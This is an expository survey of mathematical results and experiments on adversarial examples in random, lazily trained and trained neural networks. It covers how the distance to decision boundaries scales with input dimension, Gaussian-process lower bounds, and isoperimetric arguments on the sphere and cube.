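The series of theorems began with *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020). It considers ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, where each layer's width becomes a vanishing fraction of the previous one's as the input dimension n grows. For any fixed non-zero input, Daniely and Schacham proved that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, almost always finds an adversarial example that flips the sign of the output within a distance of $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors. Ordinary gradient descent also works if its steps are small enough.

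The proof only requires the gradient to stay long near x, even if it changes. A random matrix with many more columns than rows maps the unit ball onto a set that contains a ball of some fixed radius c. This remains true after many columns are deleted, as long as a constant fraction is left. A ReLU unit that is off effectively deletes a column of the next matrix. Near x only a few of the active units can switch off, so enough columns always remain, and in a network with t layers the gradient has length at least $c^t$. If x has length $\sqrt{n}$, the output there is at most about $\sqrt{\log n}$, so following the gradient downhill must bring the output to zero within a distance of about $\sqrt{\log n}/c^t$.

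Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the layers need not shrink. Bubeck and colleagues proved this for most two-layer networks. With ReLU units, their theorem covers hidden layers from about $n \log^2 n$ units, where n is the input dimension, up to a width that grows almost like $e^{n^{0.24}}$. With smooth activation functions, it covers all large widths that grow more slowly than exponentially in n. They also replaced gradient flow with a single gradient step of constant length. The success of a single step supports Goodfellow and colleagues' idea that one-step attacks work because networks are too linear.

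For ReLU units, Bubeck and colleagues add that the attacker does not need the gradient at x. The slope of a ReLU is 0 or 1, so the gradient at any input contains about half of the terms in the sum of all $a_i w_i$. Moving along this sum changes the output about 71% as fast as moving along the gradient does. The sum is the same for every input, so one direction, with the appropriate sign, works for almost any input.

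*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the single-step result to any fixed number of layers. Layer widths can increase or decrease in any order, provided the narrowest layer is wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest. The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network without biases satisfies $f(x) = \nabla f(x) \cdot x$, as a linear classifier does. At a fixed input, the gradient of a random network points in a uniformly random direction, so the output divided by the gradient's length has the same distribution as in the linear case, at any depth. The rest of the proof shows that the gradient hardly changes over a distance of this size.

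Bartlett and colleagues write the change in the gradient as a sum with one term for each layer's switching units. Each term must be small at every point in a ball around x. The usual method is to check a finite grid of points and extend the result to the points between them, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension. They therefore build a new grid at each layer narrower than all the earlier ones. The image of the ball has fewer dimensions there, which keeps the grid small enough for the rest of the proof.

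This proof assumes that every width is at least $(C L \log d_{\max})^{240L}$, where L is the number of hidden layers, $d_{\max}$ is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. Even if C is only 1, a network with two hidden layers as wide as its input would need more than $10^{1800}$ inputs. The exponent can surely be reduced a lot, but for now the theorem describes only the limit of very wide networks and guarantees nothing for networks of practical size.

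The remaining upper limits on width left open whether exponentially wide networks might be more robust. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, showed that these networks are not more robust. Their result covers networks with two or more layers, has no upper limit on width, and holds for almost any continuous activation function whose slope grows no faster than a polynomial. A single step along the gradient again finds the adversarial example.

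Earlier proofs had shown that the network is almost linear in every direction around x. Montanari and Wu show this only for the direction of the gradient. The proof is difficult because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the function. But in a two-layer network with first-layer weights W, the units' inputs at x depend only on Wx. The part of W that acts on directions perpendicular to x is independent of Wx, so they can treat it as a fresh random draw. By repeating this argument, they find the joint distribution of the output before and after the step. For ReLU units and an input of length $\sqrt{n}$, their formula implies that in the limit a step of length 1 flips the label with probability 68% and a step of length 2 with probability 95%, the same as for the linear classifier.

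For activation functions with bounded slope, they also give an explicit bound on the probability that the attack fails. One term of the bound shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$, which is 0.19 for an MNIST image before multiplying by the constants. As with Bartlett and colleagues' theorem, convergence is probably much faster in practice than the proof guarantees.

The activation function matters if the input has an unusual scale. Montanari and Wu give the example of a unit that outputs zero until its input exceeds 1. If $\|x\|_2$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, hardly any unit reaches this threshold, and a small perturbation has no effect.

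### Very deep ReLU networks

In all of these theorems the number of layers stays fixed as $n$ grows, and some limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 0.9, a random ReLU network with at least $n^3$ very wide layers has almost the same output for every input on the unit sphere, with relative differences of at most about $\sqrt{\log n / n}$. Such a network gives every input the same label, so it has no decision boundary for a perturbation to cross.

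The reason is that each layer reduces the angle between any two inputs. In a very wide layer, two vectors at an angle θ come out at an angle θ′ with

$$\cos \theta' = \frac{\sin \theta + (\pi - \theta) \cos \theta}{\pi}.$$

Two perpendicular inputs are 71 degrees apart after one layer, 60 after two and 53 after three. After 100 layers they are about 5 degrees apart.

According to the formula, each layer reduces a very small angle θ by only a fraction θ/(3π), so the layers largely preserve the smallest perturbations but shrink larger ones. This explains why the output divided by the gradient's length is still about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{n}$ in the deep network, which suggests a boundary at that distance, although none exists. The gradient is long, but it must change direction after a very short step, so first-order estimates of the distance to the boundary fail here.

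For an MNIST image, $n^3$ is about 480 million layers, so the counterexample has no direct practical relevance. Bartlett and colleagues point out that it is an open problem how vulnerability declines between a fixed depth and this extreme.

### Convolutional networks

Image classifiers have often used convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position of the image. This repetition makes a layer's weights strongly dependent, so the earlier proofs do not apply.

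Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, used an isoperimetric inequality for rotations to show that these networks have adversarial examples. The input has a vector of c channel values at each position (three for a colour photograph). Applying the same rotation to every channel vector is equivalent to rotating the first layer's weights, which does not change their distribution. One can therefore treat the input as a random member of the set of its rotated versions. If each label covers a sizeable part of this set, nearly every member is close to one with the other label.

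His strongest result is for odd activation functions, meaning that ψ(−t) = −ψ(t), as for tanh. Such a network without biases also satisfies f(−x) = −f(x), so for even c each label covers half of the set automatically. Only the first layer has to be random and convolutional, and the remaining layers can have any width, depth and weights that do not depend on the first layer's. With probability at least $1 - 2e^{-\tau^2/32}$, a point on or across the boundary lies within

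$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{c-2}} \, \|X\|_{\mathrm{sp}}$$

of the input, where $\|X\|_{\mathrm{sp}}$ is the largest singular value of the input written as a matrix with one column per position. This value is never larger than $\|x\|_2$.

A fully connected layer is the special case with a single position. So random networks with odd activation functions are vulnerable at any depth, because an odd function always divides the space equally between the two labels. The very deep ReLU networks assign the whole space to one label, so they are not vulnerable.

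For ReLU units, Daniely proved a similar result for a fixed depth, with an extra logarithmic factor. Both theorems guarantee that an adversarial example exists but give no way to find it. They are also weak for inputs with few channels. A probability of 95% requires a τ of about 10.9, so with fewer than about 120 channels the guaranteed distance can be larger than the input.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, gave an algorithm for finding adversarial examples and a better bound on their distance from the input. They proved that with probability at least 0.95, a single gradient step of constant length flips the label. If most coordinates of the input are not close to zero, this length is again of order $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ now counts all positions and channels.

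The proof requires an upper bound on how much a random convolutional layer can stretch any vector. Standard results on random matrices do not apply to the layer's full matrix because it repeats the same few random numbers many times. Daniely and Mehalel therefore use a Fourier transform to split the matrix into one small block per frequency. Each block is small enough to bound with standard methods, and they then combine the bounds over all frequencies.

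However, the theorem has conditions that Daniely's does not. The depth must be fixed, and the number of channels cannot grow much from one layer to the next. The activation function must have a continuous second derivative, so smoothed versions of the ReLU qualify but the ReLU does not. The number of channels in every layer, including the input, must be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. For a 224 by 224 photograph that logarithm is 10.8, so three colour channels are probably too few.

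### A lower bound from Gaussian processes

An upper bound on the adversarial distance does not show whether much smaller perturbations would also change the classification. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021) proved in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* that they would not for random networks. Their networks can combine fully connected layers, convolutions, pooling (which merges neighbouring positions) and ResNet skip connections. The weights and biases are Gaussian, and the number of channels or units in the hidden layers goes to infinity.

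In this limit the network's output φ is a Gaussian process. For any finite set of inputs, the outputs are jointly Gaussian over the random draw of the weights, with mean zero and a covariance K(x, y) that depends only on the architecture and the variances. The boundaries can therefore be studied as the places where a random Gaussian function crosses zero.

For an input $x_0$ and any δ between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that no boundary lies within an l1 distance of

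$$r = \frac{\delta \, \|x_0\|_2}{M A_n}, \qquad A_n = 2 + \frac{4}{\sqrt{\pi}} \left(3\sqrt{\ln(4n)} + 2 \ln(n) \sqrt{\ln(2n)}\right).$$

The factor $A_n$ grows slowly with n and is about 103 for an MNIST image. M is 1 for a fully connected network. For a convolutional network, it is the square root of the number of positions in the input divided by the number left just before the final fully connected layers. The variances of the weights and biases do not appear in the formula.

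The proof starts by fixing the output at $x_0$ to some value $\phi_0$. The output at a nearby $x$ is then $\phi_0 K(x, x_0)/K(x_0, x_0)$ plus a random fluctuation that is zero at $x_0$. The ball contains a boundary only if the fluctuation cancels the first term somewhere inside it, so the proof depends on how large the fluctuation can get.

De Palma and colleagues bound the fluctuation's average maximum with Dudley's theorem, which uses the number of small balls needed to cover the region. They work with the l1 norm because the l1 ball needs far fewer of them. About $6 \times 10^{12}$ Euclidean balls of radius 1/2 are enough to cover the unit l1 ball in 784 dimensions, whereas the unit Euclidean ball needs at least $10^{236}$. The Borell–TIS inequality then shows that the maximum rarely exceeds its average by much. Since the covariance is smooth, the fluctuation is at most about r times some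 logarithmic factors, while $\phi_0$ is typically proportional in size to $\|x_0\|_2$. Finally, they average over $\phi_0$. The chance that a Gaussian variable falls within a small distance of zero is proportional to that distance, so the chance of a boundary inside the ball is at most proportional to $r/\|x_0\|_2$.

The bounds for other norms follow because a vector's l1 norm is at most $\sqrt{n}$ times its Euclidean norm and at most n times its l-infinity norm. If all coordinates of the input have a size of about 1 and M stays fixed, the results are, up to logarithmic factors:

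| Norm | Length of the input | Smallest perturbation, at least | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | $n$ | $\sqrt{n}$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| l2 | $\sqrt{n}$ | $1$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| l-infinity | $1$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ |

In the Euclidean norm, this matches the upper bounds for networks of fixed depth, so the adversarial distance of a wide random network scales as $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{n}$.

The constants are loose, as De Palma and colleagues acknowledge. For an MNIST digit of length 9, a fully connected network and δ = 0.1, the guaranteed l1 distance is about 0.009, less than a 1% change to a single pixel. In a random linear classifier, 90% of draws have an l1 distance above about 0.34, which is almost 40 times as large. The factor M weakens the guarantee further for networks that pool heavily. For example, M is 32 for a network that reduces 224 by 224 positions to 7 by 7. A weaker guarantee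 does not prove that pooling makes a network more fragile, because the true distance may be well above the bound.

They also proved a much stronger guarantee for a direction chosen without knowledge of the weights. In a fully connected network, with probability at least one half, an input can move 31% of its own length in such a direction without meeting a boundary, for any n. Wide random networks whose depth stays fixed as n grows therefore have the same gap of about $\sqrt{n}$ between random and adversarial directions as the linear classifier.

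### A test on untrained networks

De Palma and colleagues checked the scaling on a small ResNet with three blocks. For each image size, they drew 200 sets of random weights and attacked each network at 10 images with pixel values drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. This gave 2,000 distances per size and norm.

The median distances followed the predictions closely from about n = 100 upwards. They grew like $\sqrt{n}$ in the l1 norm, stayed roughly constant in the Euclidean norm, and shrank like $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the l-infinity norm. Other architectures gave consistent results.

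Attacks can miss shorter perturbations, so this experiment could have refuted the lower bound but cannot confirm it. The agreement is convincing only if the attacks overestimate the distance by a similar factor at every size. That seems likely for functions that are nearly linear around the input, because following the gradient is then close to the best strategy. Using noise instead of photographs matters less, because the theorem holds for any fixed input.

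### Implications for trained networks

These networks are vulnerable without any training or data. The upper bounds hold for any fixed input of suitable scale, and Daniely and Schacham extend theirs to most inputs from any distribution, even if another classifier could handle the same inputs robustly. Overfitting, mislabelled examples and misleading patterns in the training set therefore cannot be necessary for adversarial examples, though they could still make a trained network more vulnerable than it was before training.

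The theorems do not apply to trained networks, because their probabilities are calculated over independent random weights for a fixed input. Training makes the weights depend on one another and on the data. Even if 99.9% of random networks are vulnerable, training might find the exceptions, and adversarial training is designed to find them. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear around their inputs. Extremely wide networks are the most likely to, because their hidden weights may barely move during training.

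The lower bound can also fail because, as De Palma and colleagues note, a network trained to give different labels to two almost identical inputs must have a boundary between them. Their guarantee extends to Bayesian inference, which draws a network at random from those consistent with the training labels, if those labels come from a random network of the same architecture. Averaged over all such labels, the trained network has the same distribution as an untrained one, so the same bound applies. It is unclear whether the labels of real photographs resemble the output of a random network closely enough for the bound to hold.

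All of these theorems also concern networks with a single output and two labels, so they do not distinguish between untargeted and targeted attacks. The linear model gives a rough idea of the difference. If each label has its own random weight vector and the attacker moves along the vector of the chosen label, the step has to be on average about 1.7 times $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{n}$ with ten labels and 3.2 times with a thousand. A targeted attack is therefore only slightly harder in this model, but the model gives every label about the same share of the space, and a trained network may not.

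## The same networks before and after training

The theorems about random weights don't show whether training moves decision boundaries closer to the data or farther away. The direct way to find out is to measure that distance in the same network before and after training. Few researchers have done this, and it is easy to get wrong because training changes the scale of a network's scores as well as the position of its boundaries.

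### What makes a comparison fair

Suppose a network gives an image scores of 2.0 and 1.4 for two labels, and the gradient of the score difference has length 0.3. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes both the margin and the gradient ten times larger, so the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary stays the same:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{original scores:} \quad & 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 \\ \text{scores times ten:} \quad & 6 / 3 = 2 \end{aligned}$$

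The two networks give every input the same label, but someone who compared only their gradients would wrongly conclude that the second network is ten times as vulnerable.

The loss gradient can mislead in the opposite direction. With two labels and cross-entropy, its length is the length of the score gradient times the probability the network gives the wrong label. If the image's correct label has the higher score, that probability is 35% with the original scores and 0.25% with the larger ones. The loss gradient therefore shrinks from 0.106 to 0.007, which makes the second network look 14 times less vulnerable.

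*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) describes networks that trained for many epochs (passes through the training data) beyond the point of lowest test loss. As training continued, their loss gradients away from the decision boundary were more often close to zero, and many were computed as exactly zero. This made the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues much less useful for locating the boundary. Researchers who relied on that attack could easily mistake the effect of long training for robustness.

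Comparing either adversarial distances or margins divided by the gradient of the score difference avoids both problems. Adversarial distances are more reliable, because dividing by the gradient assumes a constant slope and a trained network may be less linear than its random baseline. The comparison should also use the same images and attacks for both networks.

### Gradient norms and image size

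In a linear classifier with the usual initial weights, the l1 norm of the gradient grows like $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the input dimension, so an attack with a fixed limit per coordinate can shift the score by an amount that grows at the same rate. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) proved in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the norm also grows at this rate in ReLU networks of almost any architecture at initialisation.

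In the proof, the rate at which an output changes with one input coordinate is written as a sum over all paths from that coordinate to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all the units along it are on, and zero otherwise. Because the weights are independent with mean zero, the product of two different paths' contributions averages to zero, so the expected square of the sum is the sum of the expected squares.

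A unit with k inputs has weights of variance 2/k, and its ReLU is on half of the time, so each step along a path multiplies the expected square by 1/k. In a fully connected network with two hidden layers of $N_1$ and $N_2$ units, $N_1 N_2$ paths lead from one input coordinate to the output. Apart from a constant factor, the expected square of the gradient's coordinate is therefore

$$N_1 N_2 \times \frac{1}{n} \times \frac{1}{N_1} \times \frac{1}{N_2} = \frac{1}{n}.$$

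The widths of the hidden layers cancel at any depth. Each coordinate of the gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, so the gradient's Euclidean length does not depend on n and its l1 norm grows like $\sqrt{n}$. The margin at initialisation does not grow with n if the pixel values stay the same size. The l-infinity distance to the boundary should therefore shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$, which agrees with the theorems on random networks.

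The proof covers convolutional networks but not ResNets, whose skip connections do not have random weights. Average pooling reduces the gradients. The calculation also assumes that whether a unit is on does not depend on the weights, which is a good approximation at initialisation. These assumptions can fail after training, so only experiments could show whether the growth persists.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels on a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. They then trained separate convolutional networks for each size, all with the same number of parameters. Copying pixels adds no information, so a network could average the copies and behave exactly as it would on the original photograph. The l1 norm of its gradient would then not grow.

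After ordinary training, the average l1 norm of the loss gradient on test images was still proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, so it grew eightfold from the smallest images to the largest. PGD attacks with the same limit per pixel also changed the labels of more images at larger sizes, although accuracy on clean images did not depend on size.

Adversarial training with PGD weakened the growth of vulnerability with image size, and large enough training perturbations eliminated it. Accuracy hardly fell until the growth was almost gone, at perturbations of about 0.0001 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. The robustly trained networks reached about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at every size, as if they had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels.

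Shrinking images, however, is not a good substitute for adversarial training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 80,000 real photographs in 12 classes, which they shrank from 256 pixels on a side instead of enlarging. Vulnerability depended on size much as before, but adversarial training achieved a better trade-off on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones.

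These experiments show how vulnerability grows with image size, but not whether training raises or lowers it at a given size. The gradients of trained networks could be ten times as long as those of their random baselines at every resolution and still grow like $\sqrt{n}$. The attack results are more convincing, because the share of images that change label does not depend on the scale of the scores.

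Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that during training, the loss gradients became shorter on training images but longer on test images, and the gap between the two grew like $\sqrt{n}$. They suggest that away from the training images, networks tend to return to the gradients they had at initialisation.

Growing scores alone could produce much of this gap. In the earlier example, multiplying the scores by ten shortened the loss gradient. If the network had misclassified the image by the same margin, the same change would have lengthened the gradient from 0.19 to 3.0. Trained networks misclassify very few training images but a larger share of test images, so growing scores would move the training and test averages apart even if no boundary moved.

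Scale is probably only part of the explanation, though. Late in training, the test loss and the networks' vulnerability to attacks rose together, while the test error was still falling. Stopping earlier made the networks less vulnerable but lowered their accuracy by a few points.

### A direct comparison with random baselines

De Palma and colleagues measured adversarial distances in trained networks and in random networks of the same design. They used the small ResNet with three blocks from their test of the scaling law, without batch normalisation (rescaling of each layer's signals during training) or dropout (random removal of units during training). The network had two outputs, so they grouped the classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10 into two labels each. It had to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST, and airplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships from automobiles, cats, dogs, horses and trucks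 in CIFAR-10.

The MNIST networks reached an average accuracy of 99.8% on training images and 99.4% on test images after 15 epochs. The CIFAR-10 networks reached 98.8% and 82.5% after 25 epochs. The researchers attacked both kinds of network on training images, test images and images of random pixels. They ran several attacks designed for the l1 norm, with various settings, and kept the shortest successful perturbation. An attack succeeded if it changed the network's label for the image, whether or not the original label was correct.

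On MNIST, training hardly changed the median distance for real digits but shortened it for random images. On CIFAR-10, training shortened the distance for all three kinds of image by a factor of about three.

Training reduces the distance to the boundary by a factor of three, which is small compared with the effect of dimension. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and the square root of 3,072 is about 55, so the distance in a random network is already on the order of one fifty-fifth of the image's length. If this result is typical, most of the vulnerability of an ordinarily trained network exists before training.

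De Palma and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference between the datasets. MNIST digits all have a black background and fill most of the frame, so a network can more easily place them far from its boundaries. CIFAR-10 photographs vary in background, scale and viewing angle. The CIFAR-10 networks also overfitted, with a gap of 16.3 percentage points between training and test accuracy, and may have relied on noise-like signals.

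Overfitting cannot explain all of the results, because training also shortened the distance for random images on MNIST, where the accuracy gap was only 0.4 points. Training may bring boundaries closer in most of the input space but keep them away from the data when the classes are easy to separate, though the experiment does not test this.

Their last explanation is the training method. They cite earlier work in which networks trained by stochastic gradient descent were less robust than those trained by Bayesian inference. Their theorem ties Bayesian networks to random ones under certain assumptions, so they expect the distances of Bayesian networks to be closer to the random baseline.

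De Palma and colleagues' theory of random networks suggests that the share of images with a boundary within a distance r should grow in proportion to r. The trained networks showed this pattern for random images except at the largest distances, and even for training and test images except at the smallest and largest distances. They conjecture that their guarantee can be extended to trained networks, but this linear growth is only weak support, because many smooth distributions look linear over a limited range.

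The comparison used only small images and two labels, and the trained networks all had one architecture and faced attacks in only one norm. The attacks may also overestimate the distance by different amounts in random and trained networks. Gradient attacks should work almost perfectly on a nearly linear random network. If they work less well after training, the true reduction on CIFAR-10 is larger than threefold, and the distances for MNIST digits may also have shrunk.

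A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that compares networks at the scale of modern image classifiers before and after training. Recent studies more often compare trained networks with one another, as Paiton and colleagues do with ordinarily and adversarially trained networks.

### Predictive but fragile directions

A network can classify well only if its scores respond to differences between the classes, and an attacker can exploit that response. Jetley, Lord and Torr tested how closely accuracy and vulnerability are connected in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018). For each class they found points near its boundary, computed how sharply the score difference curves there in every direction, and averaged the results over many images.

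The same change along the most sharply curved directions pushed very different images towards the same class. In one CIFAR-10 network, adding a mild pattern of diamond-shaped stripes to an image of a deer made the network classify it as a frog, and the pattern had much the same effect on other images. Changes along the flattest directions had almost no effect on any score.

Jetley and colleagues then kept only a chosen set of directions in the images. The networks often retained most of their accuracy with a relatively small number of the most curved directions, while the flattest directions contributed little. The perturbations found by standard attacks lay largely in the directions useful for classification. When the researchers confined an attack to a chosen set of directions, it needed only a small perturbation if those directions preserved the recognisable object, and a much larger one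 otherwise.

This makes it hard to defend a network by discarding the vulnerable directions. Jetley and colleagues shrank 2,000 ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels on a side and enlarged them again before giving them to AlexNet. Perturbations that changed every label without this step changed only 42% with it, but accuracy also fell from 57.8% to 48.1%. Making the same perturbations ten times as large raised the success rate to 88%, and their norm was still only about 1.5% of the images' norm. An attack designed for the modified network could use even smaller perturbations.

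The experiments explain which directions attacks on a trained network take, but not why its decision boundary should be closer to the inputs than an untrained network's. An untrained network also has directions to which it is most sensitive. For training to bring the boundary closer, the classes must differ by only a small amount in the directions it selects.

Suppose the averages of two classes are 0.2 apart along some direction, and the images in each class vary along it with a standard deviation of 0.03. A boundary halfway between the averages is 3.3 standard deviations from each, so a classifier that uses only this direction misclassifies about 0.04% of images. But a typical image is only 0.1 from the boundary, closer than the 0.3 or so estimated earlier for an MNIST digit in a random linear classifier. Training that rewards only accuracy does not penalize a classifier for using such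 a direction.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues call patterns of this kind non-robust features in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argue that standard datasets contain many features that are highly predictive but brittle and incomprehensible to people, and that these features directly cause adversarial examples. They built some training sets meant to contain only robust features and others meant to contain only non-robust ones.

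*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical reply, accepts that the features are not just a product of overfitting to one training set, because they help predict the labels of new natural images. The noise-like signals that De Palma and colleagues suspect are behind their CIFAR-10 result could therefore be real regularities in the photographs. In that case, closing the gap between training and test accuracy would not necessarily restore the lost distance.

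Researchers disagree about whether such features should be called useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that Ilyas and colleagues assessed usefulness too narrowly, and proposes testing whether the features also help in types of learning other than supervised classification. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as a rival cause of adversarial examples. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap and interfere with each other.

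Since random networks are vulnerable without having learned any features, the feature explanation can at most account for what training adds.

### Training that stays close to the initial weights

Some of a trained network's vulnerability may be left over from its random initialisation. Very wide networks can fit the training data while each unit's weights barely move, which researchers call lazy training. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) proved that such networks keep the vulnerability they had at initialisation.

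The theorem applies to the two-layer ReLU network of Bubeck and colleagues, with m hidden units and output weights fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$, except that the hidden weights start with variance 1 and the inputs have length 1. Training counts as lazy if no unit's weight vector moves farther than $C/\sqrt{m}$ for some constant C. For any fixed input, with high probability, a single gradient step of length about $1/\sqrt{n}$ flips the label for all lazily trained networks at once.

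The result holds for all weights within the permitted distance of their initial values, regardless of how they depend on the training data or which algorithm produced them. This includes weights produced by adversarial training, provided they stay within that distance. The result also holds for networks whose weights are a positive multiple of lazily trained ones, because this rescaling does not move the decision boundaries.

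At initialisation the output is about 1 in size and its gradient has a length of order $\sqrt{n}$. If all m units move by $C/\sqrt{m}$ in the most effective direction, the output changes by at most

$$m \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \times \frac{C}{\sqrt{m}} = C.$$

Such a change can correct the labels of the training images, but it does not grow with n. Only on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ of the m units switch on or off at a given input, so the gradient keeps most of its length. Dividing a bounded output by a gradient of order $\sqrt{n}$ gives a distance of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, as before training.

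The theorem requires a width of at least $n^{2.4}$ and at most a constant times $e^{n^{0.24}}$, where $n$ is the number of input coordinates. If all unspecified constants are 1, the lower bound for MNIST is about 9 million units and the upper bound is about 140, so no width qualifies. With these constants, the bounds are compatible only when inputs have at least about three million coordinates. The proof therefore applies to the limit of large $n$, and evidence for ordinary sizes has to come from experiments.

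Wang and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 hidden units to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, using images of 25 to 784 pixels. They stopped training if any unit left the lazy range. All the networks had test errors below 1%. The shortest successful gradient step, relative to the length of the input, fell roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$. When they allowed the weights to move farther, the attacks needed longer steps.

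They also trained networks adversarially while keeping the weights within a set distance of their initial values. With 1,000 units and a limit of $10/\sqrt{m}$, accuracy under PGD dropped sharply to zero once perturbations exceeded about $5/\sqrt{n}$. For full-size digits and perturbations a fifth as long as the image, a limit slightly above $25/\sqrt{m}$ was enough for the networks to become completely robust to PGD. With 1,000 units, this limit is 0.79, about 3% of the initial length of a weight vector. So, at least on this easy task, small changes to a network's random initial weights can make it robust.

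Lazy training may help explain why trained networks so often remain about as vulnerable as random ones. It is a poor explanation for the shorter distances on CIFAR-10, because moving farther from the initial weights made Wang and colleagues' networks more robust. Learned features seem a more likely cause of the shorter distances.

Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, separated the two sources mathematically in a simplified setting where a network learns a quadratic function from unlimited Gaussian data. They measured the network's sensitivity by the average squared length of its gradient, divided by the same quantity for the target function. Gradients are a reasonable measure here because the network has to reproduce the target's values, which fixes the scale of its output.

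A fully trained network with at least as many hidden units as inputs ends up with a ratio of 1, which means it is exactly as sensitive as the function it has learned. Its initial weights no longer have any effect. With fewer units the ratio may fall below 1, but the network can become less sensitive only by fitting the target less well. Its test error, divided by the error from always predicting zero, equals 1 minus the ratio, so a ratio of 0.8 means a relative error of 0.2. After lazy training, by contrast, the initial random function remains part of the final one, and starting weights that are too large make the network less robust.

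Experiments on other kinds of network also suggest that the starting weights can affect robustness after training. In *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025) found gaps of up to 50% in robustness between initialisation methods, mainly in networks that process graphs of linked nodes. They also proved an upper bound on how much an attack can change the output, and this bound rises with the size of the initial weights and the number of epochs. The bound is very loose, because in its basic form it includes a factor for each layer, and each factor doubles every epoch. A rising upper bound also does not prove that vulnerability itself rises.

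*Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (2021) describes a search for robust subnetworks, which keep some of a network's weights and drop the rest. Subnetworks from random networks were more robust than those from ordinarily trained networks, and subnetworks from adversarially trained networks were the most robust. But the search used adversarial examples to decide which weights to keep, which is itself a form of training, so these subnetworks are not random baselines.

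## A geometric bound that links a class's share of the input space to its vulnerability

The theorems on random and lazily trained networks depend on how the network's weights were produced. Another argument uses only the share of the input space that each label covers. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* that if a decision region fills at most half of the space, most of its volume lies close to its boundary, regardless of the region's shape or the classifier that produced it.

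### Expansion on the sphere

The ε-expansion of a set A, written A(ε), is A together with every point at most ε away from it. An isoperimetric inequality gives the least volume A(ε) can have for a given volume of A. The name comes from the old geometric problem of finding the shape with the smallest surface for a given volume. The answer is a ball, and because it has so little surface, it gains little volume when it expands.

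Shafahi and colleagues begin with data on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. They measure distances along the surface, and the size of a set is the fraction of the surface it covers. On the sphere, any set that covers at least half of the surface expands at least as much as a half sphere does. The ε-expansion of a half sphere misses at most a fraction

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}} \; \exp\left(-\frac{n-1}{2}\,\epsilon^2\right)$$

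of the surface. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, expanding one half by 0.1 still leaves 45% of the surface uncovered. In 784 dimensions it leaves at most 1.3%. The distance from the equator to the pole is 1.57 in both cases, but a single coordinate of a random point on the sphere has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is only 0.036 in 784 dimensions. Almost the whole surface is therefore within 0.1 of the equator.

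Suppose the region R that a classifier assigns to some label covers at most half of the sphere. Then everything outside R covers at least half, so its ε-expansion covers all but at most a fraction δ of the sphere. A point of R is called safe if no point outside R lies within ε of it. The safe points are exactly those the expansion doesn't cover, so they make up at most a fraction δ of the sphere. If R is exactly half of the sphere, n is 784 and ε is 0.1, at most 2.5% of R is safe.

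The straight line between two points on the sphere is never longer than the path along the surface, so the result also holds for Euclidean distance.

### From the sphere to the cube

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube. Unlike on the sphere, where the half sphere always expands least, no single shape in the cube expands least at every distance. If a flat cut halfway along one axis divides the cube in two, 20% of each half lies more than 0.4 from the cut. If the cut is instead perpendicular to a long diagonal, about 17% of each half does when n is large. At a distance of 0.5, the figures are zero for the first cut and about 8% for the second.

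Shafahi and colleagues therefore use an inequality that gives a minimum without identifying the shape that attains it. For a set A of volume V and Euclidean distance,

$$\mathrm{vol}\,A(\epsilon) \;\ge\; \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(V) + \sqrt{2\pi}\,\epsilon\right),$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t.

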